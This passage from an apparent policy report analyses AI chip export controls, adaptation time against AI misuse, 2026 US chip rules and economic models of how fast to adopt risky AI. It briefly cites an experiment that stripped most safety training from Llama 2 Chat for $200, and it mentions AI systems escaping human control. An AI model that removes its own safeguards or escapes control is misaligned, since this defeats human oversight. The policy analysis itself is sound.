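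The formula treats people as fully unprotected until the last day. If protection instead builds up steadily over the 12 months, each month of delay prevents less harm than the one before. In a society that would suffer 1 unit of harm a month without protection, total harm is 2.67 units if the capability spreads after 4 months and 0.17 if it spreads after 10. The control therefore prevents 94% of the harm, although it shortens exposure by only 75%. The first month of delay prevents 0.63 units and the sixth prevents 0.21, because most of the protection is in place by then.

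Governments also have to guess when the capability will spread, and planning around the average date is dangerous because it can understate the exposure. Suppose preparation takes 12 months and the capability is equally likely to spread after 2 months or after 18. If preparation starts today, people are exposed for 10 months in the first case and not at all in the second, an average of 5 months. Planning around the average date, 10 months from now, would give an estimate of only 2 months.

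### What a cut in compute buys

We can use the lag formula from the model of falling costs to calculate how much a chip control adds to S. A control that divides a rival's compute by k delays the rival by ln(k) / ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

| Cut in the rival's compute | Delay if r is 3.92 | Delay if r is 8.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| By a quarter | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |
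| By half | 6 months | 4 months |
| Tenfold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Hundredfold | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |

Each further tenfold cut adds the same delay but is harder to enforce than the last. The delays in the table also depend on the rival benefiting from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. If the control instead fixes the number of operations the rival can perform, only better algorithms help it. A tenfold cut then delays the rival by 2.2 years if algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, and by 1.3 years if they improve 6-fold.

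Efficiency could also improve faster than either rate in the table. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which leading models automate research into better algorithms, making it cheaper for everyone else to reach dangerous capabilities. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate discussed earlier, a tenfold cut would delay a rival by only about six months.

A control may delay one rival much longer than it delays everyone else's access to a capability. Suppose a Chinese laboratory usually publishes a comparable model 4 months after the leader, and a control sets its training back by 20 months. If another publisher is 10 months behind the leader, attackers get the capability after 10 months instead of 4, so the control has delayed them by 6 months. If the other publisher is only 5 months behind, the control has delayed them by 1 month.

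### When a control can last

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A government targets the frontier when it wants to stop a rival from building the world's best model, and a fixed capability when it wants to stop a terrorist from getting AI help with smallpox. The fixed-capability target gets harder to meet every year.

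Toner asks us to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Chip controls can work for longer against a frontier target. If a leader and its rival both increase their effective compute 14-fold a year, but a control keeps the rival's compute at a tenth of the leader's, the rival stays about ten and a half months behind for as long as the control works. On a mighty metric, that lag could be a lasting disadvantage, even though the rival still reaches every capability the leader has reached.

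A control could permanently keep a rival from reaching a fixed capability only if the rival's effective compute stopped growing before it reached the required level. That could happen if the government held the rival's supply of raw compute constant and algorithms stopped improving, but current trends give little reason to expect algorithmic progress to stop.

Training thresholds have the same weakness as the uranium inspectors. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained on biological sequences. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^23 in about 6.7 years. If chips also get cheaper, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 by then. To keep covering that capability, a regulator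 would have to lower the threshold until it applied to anyone who spent $10,000 on training.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so chip controls limit how many copies an actor can run but rarely stop it from running one. Governments may be unable to find all the copies later, so Sastry and colleagues want them to regulate training as well as use. They cite an experiment that no limit on training runs would have caught, in which researchers used one processor and $200 to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

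Kembery calls the set of assumptions behind these policies the "Big Compute" paradigm. It appeals to regulators partly because the size of a training run gives early warning of what a model can do. Kembery expects that warning to become less reliable as developers learn to improve models after training and to train them on scattered machines. The dissertation cites an estimate that the cost of a given capability falls a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which is close to our 3.92.

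Kembery suggests governing access to algorithms, protecting sensitive research and overseeing decentralised computing, rather than relying on compute controls alone. These measures would be hard to enforce without intruding on ordinary research and private computers. Kembery also admits that unknown limits could stop models from shrinking much further, in which case the older policies would work for longer.

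### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 it relaxed one part of the rules and tightened another.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Officials now judge each application separately. The bureau also set conditions, such as independent testing of the chips in the United States and adequate security at the buyer.

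In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery through a subsidiary abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

Chinese companies could still rent chips remotely. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* (2026), Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

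On 16 November the bureau issued an interim rule to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November.

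According to the table above, the rule would delay Chinese laboratories by 1.6 to 2.5 months if it removed a quarter of the compute available to every one of them, and by 2.3 to 3.6 months if it removed a third. Licensed H200 chips or smuggled chips could replace some of the lost compute and shorten the delay. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

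The delay could be longer for a laboratory that relies heavily on rented chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. If that is right and a laboratory lost nine-tenths of its training compute, the delay would be over a year. The national average is a poor guide to such a company.

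The limit of 750 chips constrains a developer trying to train a frontier model much more than one trying to match a fixed capability. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about the H100, 750 of these chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in three months, roughly a sixtieth of a training run of 10^26 operations. A company limited to renting that much compute would struggle to train a leading model. But GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If algorithms have improved 2.8-fold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could now match it with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, which the same 750 chips could perform in just over three weeks.

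### Using the time

A delay of a few months is useful only if people know what to do with it. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or less attractive; defence, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage if it succeeds.

A terrorist group might use AI to attack a city's power grid. Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute such groups could deter some attacks. The power company could use AI to find and repair flaws in its systems, and share warnings with other companies. If an attack succeeded, hospitals with backup generators would keep working, and engineers who had rehearsed a restart could restore power sooner. If these measures halved the number of attacks, the share that succeeded and the damage from each success, only an eighth of the original harm would remain, even though no single measure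 stopped more than half of it.

Some protection has to be invented first, as airbags were. Society may also be slow to use a remedy that already exists. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. P should therefore include the time it takes to recognise a threat, choose a response, pay for it, put it in place and check that it works. P may be several months even if a software company writes a patch in a day.

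Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give people more time, and also want governments to look for threats before the models exist. They cite the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which began funding better protection of infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws. Starting that early makes B negative in the exposure formula.

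Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in leading models and its wide availability. She suggests lengthening it from both ends. Developers can delay the spread by keeping new capabilities private for a while, and researchers can forecast them more clearly so that preparation begins sooner. A defender-first window is one way to use the buffer, but much of what she proposes does not involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery from large cyberattacks.

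Many of these projects would take longer than the four to seven months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones. A universal flu vaccine, also on Toner's list, would take far longer. Governments would therefore have to start such projects based on forecasts, and would spend some of the money on threats that never appeared. In early 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

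There may also be no buffer. If someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, attackers and defenders learn of the capability at the same time. Toner does not claim her strategy would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several threats arrived together. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

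### Restriction or resilience

Others want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Toner thinks Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the clearest case for this in a paper. They argue that some terrorists would use AI to kill on a huge scale if they could, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single success might cause millions of deaths. They therefore propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

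The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so restrictions would have to become increasingly intrusive as costs fell. They prefer resilience, meaning preparation to limit the damage from attacks, accidents and sudden leaks.

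Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, those companies and the governments that license them decide what everyone else can do. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only the companies' own staff could study the models closely enough to make them safer.

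They add that a strategy built on restriction fails badly if the restriction fails. Suppose a government expects a control to hold for two years and plans to finish its protection in month 20. If the model's weights leak in month 4, the government is exposed for 16 months, twice as long as if it had finished the same work in month 12. This risk is a good reason to work just as fast with a control as without one. But the control and the 12-month plan together protect a government at least as well as the plan alone, unless the control itself slows the work.

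A control that delays the spread of AI models might also slow protection against them by keeping the best models from defenders. If a six-month delay in the spread makes protection take four months longer, it shortens exposure by only two months, and if protection takes more than six months longer, the control lengthens exposure. Giving defenders early access would reduce the slowdown in protection.

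The two camps disagree less about short delays than they seem to. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a modest intervention and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. They think restriction can gain a few months at most. Toner has found that some advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also have in mind a delay of only a year or two.

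They still disagree mainly about the value of P. With a P of 12 months, a six-month control cuts exposure from 8 months to 2. With a P of ten years, the same control cuts it from 116 months to 110, which is hardly worth having. People who think protection against engineered pathogens will take decades, or will never be good enough, will see little value in a short delay and want to prevent the spread altogether, but those who think we already know how to protect ourselves will want to start putting that protection in place.

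A long P also makes restriction much more intrusive. To hold a capability back for ten years while costs fell 3.92-fold a year, a government would have to prevent a training run that cost $100 million at the start and about $120 at the end. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, the control would have to apply to almost anyone with a computer. Even if advocates of restriction are right that nothing else would be enough, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that no free society could enforce restriction.

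Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence for a short P. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people and been free to download for years, and they have become standard tools for defenders. In biology, governments can already control the materials and equipment that an attacker needs. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will work against bioterrorism with AI. That is true of each attempt, but the total number of successful attacks could still rise. If screening stops 90% of attempts and AI makes attempts 50 times as common, five times as many will succeed as with neither screening nor AI.

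Their own account of how slowly institutions change raises a further difficulty. They expect hospitals and other safety-critical organisations to take many years to adopt advanced AI, though the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. An attacker, as they acknowledge in the follow-up, does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt the technology, but a defender often does. If they are right about adoption, P could therefore be long for the schools, hospitals and small agencies they most want to protect. They also concede that the American government has so far done little to build resilience, which they blame on slow procedures and too many opportunities to block action.

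The value of a delay probably differs between threats. Defenders might be able to protect most widely used software with a year of hard work, so a delay of several months could be valuable there. For a pathogen with no treatment, it may be better to place a lasting restriction on the laboratory supplies an attacker would need. Cheaper equipment could eventually weaken that restriction, but better training algorithms would not make the supplies easier to buy.

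## Weighing the benefits of adoption against the risk of disaster

Delaying a technology gives people time to prepare, but it also postpones any benefits. A government that ignored those benefits would never let anyone use a technology that might be dangerous. Economists have therefore asked how fast society should adopt a technology that raises output but may cause a disaster.

Models of this tradeoff give very different answers. In one, the best policy is to spread adoption over 40 to 60 years. In another, the best policy is either to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction or to stop at once, depending on a small change in the assumed numbers. In a third, faster growth makes extinction less likely.

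### Adopting one sector at a time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that all start with an old technology. A new technology would work in every sector, and its productivity grows faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. The paper calls this outcome a disaster. Every sector using the new technology would then suffer damage in proportion to how powerful the technology had become, and some could not switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harmed their pupils.

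At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to 5.3%.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology:

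N − O > m × h × k × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The chance that a disaster is coming is m, its yearly rate of arrival is h, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is k. The disaster does damage equal to d times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The first term in the brackets is the output from the old technology that the sector would lose for good, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

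Suppose output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, k is 50% and ρ is 4%. After 30 years, the new technology produces 20% more than the old one. If we set old output at 1, a sector that switches gains 0.20 a year. Its expected loss is 0.18 if d is 2, so it should switch, but 0.29 if d is 3, so it should wait.

In the example, d ranges evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors. The table, calculated from the formula, shows the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

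| Years | Chance that a disaster is coming | Best adoption if new output grows 2.6% a year | Best adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption begins in the safest sectors and speeds up as a disaster becomes less likely. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for most of the period, because its damage also grows faster. A sector that cannot stop using it loses far more, while a sector that waits another year gives up only that year's gain. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly net loss that starts at one year's output and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 years' output if growth is 2.6% (1/0.014) and 500 years' output if growth is 3.8% (1/0.002).

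This result depends heavily on the discount rate. The figure of 500 is so large because the 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate. If we raise the discount rate to 6% and change nothing else, full adoption takes about 31 years at 2.6% growth and 24 years at 3.8%, so the technology with faster growth should now spread sooner. The model also cannot handle growth above the discount rate, because the present value of future output would be infinite.

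The best pace of adoption also depends on the size of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption. The argument for slowing a promising technology therefore applies to its most dangerous uses and may not apply to others.

### Why firms move too fast

A firm deciding whether to switch uses the same formula but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. If that damage is the square root of the damage to society, a firm in a sector where d is 4 acts as if d were 2. At 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would then be using the new technology after 30 years, compared with the 29% that would be best for society.

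Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster in social media would do 5 units of damage, of which the companies would bear only 1, while a disaster in hospitals would do 2 units, all borne by the hospitals. Hospitals should adopt first, but social media companies will do so because they bear less of the damage themselves. A uniform tax on using the technology cannot correct this, because any tax high enough to delay social media companies until their use is safe enough will delay hospitals even longer.

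A separate tax for each sector could make firms account for the expected damage they ignore. The best tax equals that damage. In the example, it starts at 143% of the new technology's output for social media companies and zero for hospitals. After 30 years without a disaster, the tax on social media companies falls to 38% of output.

Setting such taxes would take detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a simpler rule, under which the most dangerous sectors may not use the technology until a set date and the rest may use it freely. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. A regulator would still need to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act is an attempt at this kind of classification.

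Taxes have another weakness if developers disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a regulator cannot see what a developer privately expects, so it cannot calculate the right tax. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

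### When people learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use makes people more likely to notice it.

The model has two periods. In each period, AI brings a benefit of b per unit of adoption. If AI is harmful, it also does damage of d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, society finds out with probability x. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and society values the second period at 90% of the first. Without this chance to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 25%.

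| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if society can reverse it | Best first-period adoption if society cannot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's expressions for expected welfare, because some of the formulas the 2024 manuscript derives from them appear to be wrong.

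At a 35% chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period if everyone adopts AI. But it then knows whether AI is harmful, and can stop using it or continue safely. That knowledge is worth 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, so full adoption is worthwhile if it is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, society learns about the harm but cannot stop using AI.

Gans shows that uncertainty alone is not a reason for delay. A government also has to ask how it would find out about any harm. Tests might reveal whether a model can write malicious software, but they are unlikely to reveal what ten years of using AI tutors does to children. Even so, learning through use rarely requires everyone to take part. If a trial in 5% of schools would reveal the harm almost as reliably as use in all of them, the case for rapid adoption would largely disappear. Gans rules this out by assuming that a 5%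 trial has only a 5% chance of detecting harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The firm may ignore some of the harm or gain more than its share of the benefits, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator limits the firm to the speed at which it would scale up the technology if it were in control, and updates this limit as it learns more.

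Such a limit might let 10% of hospitals use an AI system this year and 30% next year if no serious problems appear. If they do, the limit stays at 10%. Hospitals are always free to adopt the system more slowly than the limit allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case outcome across everything the firm might know and every way it might weigh the benefits and harms. The limit works because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, so if the firm prefers to hold back, perhaps because it has found a problem or expects to learn more soon, society benefits too. But the proof assumes a single firm that the regulator can observe and stop.

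### How much risk of extinction growth can justify

The damage in these models can be large, but people survive to repair it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that might kill everyone. Each year of using it raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, which makes v about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

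How long society should continue depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, which in turn depends on the curvature of utility, γ, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being has an upper limit. Richer people then gain less from further consumption, but would still lose just as much life in a disaster.

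| Curvature of utility, γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The table assumes a risk of 1% a year, and in each case society stops when v reaches 10. Jones admits that the risk figures are made up, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on γ. Many economists use values above 1, which make society much more cautious.

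Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With a γ of 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even if success brought infinite consumption, the limit would rise only to 7.1%. With this γ, well-being is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain.

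The highest acceptable risk changes if AI also helps people live longer. The next table shows that risk when successful AI leaves the death rate at 1% a year, and when it halves the rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
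| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

A simple calculation explains most of the increase. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and the death rate adds another 1%. A constant level of well-being is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of that well-being today. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the same level is worth 1/0.015, or 67, years. A gamble that raises the value of the future from 50 to 67 is worth taking at any risk up to 25%, even if consumption doesn't rise.

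This result depends on treating extinction as only the death of each individual. Jones points out that the model doesn't distinguish a 10% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who considers the first much worse should set a lower limit. But giving more weight to future generations doesn't necessarily lower the limit. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves, because future generations would live longer too.

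The model also allows only two choices, accepting the AI today or rejecting it. If safety research could halve the risk within ten years, society might do better to wait. An online extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, examines such pauses. The version released in August 2025, which corrected a programming error, shows that pausing is sometimes best.

### Unequal gains

Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a γ of 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept only 0.8%.

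But this assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the poorer person's consumption grows by only 1% a year because the owners of AI companies take most of the gains, the highest acceptable risk for them falls from 4% to 0.4%. A 1% risk would then be worth taking for the average American but not for the poorer one, though both face the same chance of dying. So a government cannot judge from average growth alone whether a risk is acceptable to its citizens.

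### When faster growth is safer

Jones treats doing without AI as perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) see danger even without AI, because the world already has nuclear weapons and may soon have engineered pathogens. If a stage of technology is dangerous simply because those weapons exist, passing through it quickly reduces the total risk.

Suppose the current stage of technology carries a 0.5% risk of extinction a year and lasts 100 years, after which better technology makes the world safe. The chance of surviving this stage is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78%. If technology stops advancing, the risk never ends, and the chance of survival falls to 8% after 500 years and keeps falling.

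This argument for hurrying works only if there is a safe future to reach. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that we may reach one because societies spend more on safety as they get richer. In their model, society can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. It gives up nothing while it is poor, so the danger grows with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption and the danger falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, the same condition that makes people cautious in Jones's model.

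In their example, γ is 1.5, the current risk is about 0.1% a year, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small but important to anybody who cares about the very long future.

Developing technology may itself be dangerous, regardless of how dangerous it is to live with afterwards. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner changes when a disaster might happen, not how likely it is. But if doing many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, moving faster raises the total risk.

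Both kinds of danger can exist at once. Suppose living with current technology carries a 0.4% risk of disaster a year, while developing new technology adds 0.1% a year at today's speed and four times as much at twice that speed. The table shows the chance of a disaster during a stage that would last 100 years at today's speed.

| Speed of development | Length of stage | Risk per year | Chance of disaster |
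|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 200 years | 0.425% | 57% |
| Today's | 100 years | 0.5% | 39% |
| Double | 50 years | 0.8% | 33% |
| Four times | 25 years | 2% | 39% |

In this case, the safest speed is twice today's. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

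The basic argument applies to a balanced acceleration, in which protective technology advances as quickly as dangerous technology. It does not support speeding up AI alone. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves at a fixed pace, and speeding up the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. If AI helps people design pathogens years before anyone can make vaccines faster, the world would be closer to that example than to the balanced case.

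They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, a commenter gives a reason to expect such a failure: a country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is.

### When many actors decide

Each of these models has a single planner or regulator who can set the pace for everybody. Jones's condition can also be applied to ten equally rich countries that decide separately. Each can use an AI that raises its own consumption by 10% a year and adds 0.5% a year to the risk of human extinction. If v is 6, the risk a country adds is as bad for it as losing 3% of its consumption. This is less than the 10% it gains, so every country uses the AI. The total risk is then about 5% a year, which is as bad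 for each country as losing 30% of its consumption, so all ten would be better off if nobody used it.

Together, the countries should accept a total risk of at most 1.7% a year, but each would add that much by itself. The gap grows in proportion to the number of countries. A country that gives up its AI alone loses 10% growth and reduces the total risk only from 5% to 4.5%. Jones's limits therefore apply to a decision that the countries make together, and a government that used them to justify its own programme would take too much risk.

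When the harm stays within each country, having many decision-makers can instead make adoption too slow. Suppose two countries face Gans's irreversible choice with a 25% chance of harm, and each can learn from the other's experience. If one adopts fully, it gains nothing on average, while the other can wait for the result and gain an average of 0.68. Each would rather the other went first, and if both wait, neither learns anything. Sharing the cost of a limited trial would help them more than a race or a pause.

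Slow adoption protects society only against harm from its own dependence on the technology. Malicious actors can use a model as soon as they get a copy, however slowly the rest of society adopts it.

Releasing a model's weights also makes the harm harder to reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the sectors can return to the old technology after a disaster. If none could, full adoption at 2.6% growth should take about 53 years instead of 43. But if a model's weights are public, switching back would not end its misuse, so the decision to release the weights matters more than how fast firms adopt the model.

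The lesson that holds up best when there are many decision-makers is that those who receive the benefits and bear only part of the harm will adopt AI too fast. Adding more decision-makers makes this worse when the harm spreads across borders. A government can act on this lesson without waiting for others where the harm would fall mainly on its own people. It can delay AI in the services that would be hardest to repair and test it first in a few places. For a danger that crosses borders, knowing the best speed for the world is of little use to a single government unless others agree to keep to it.
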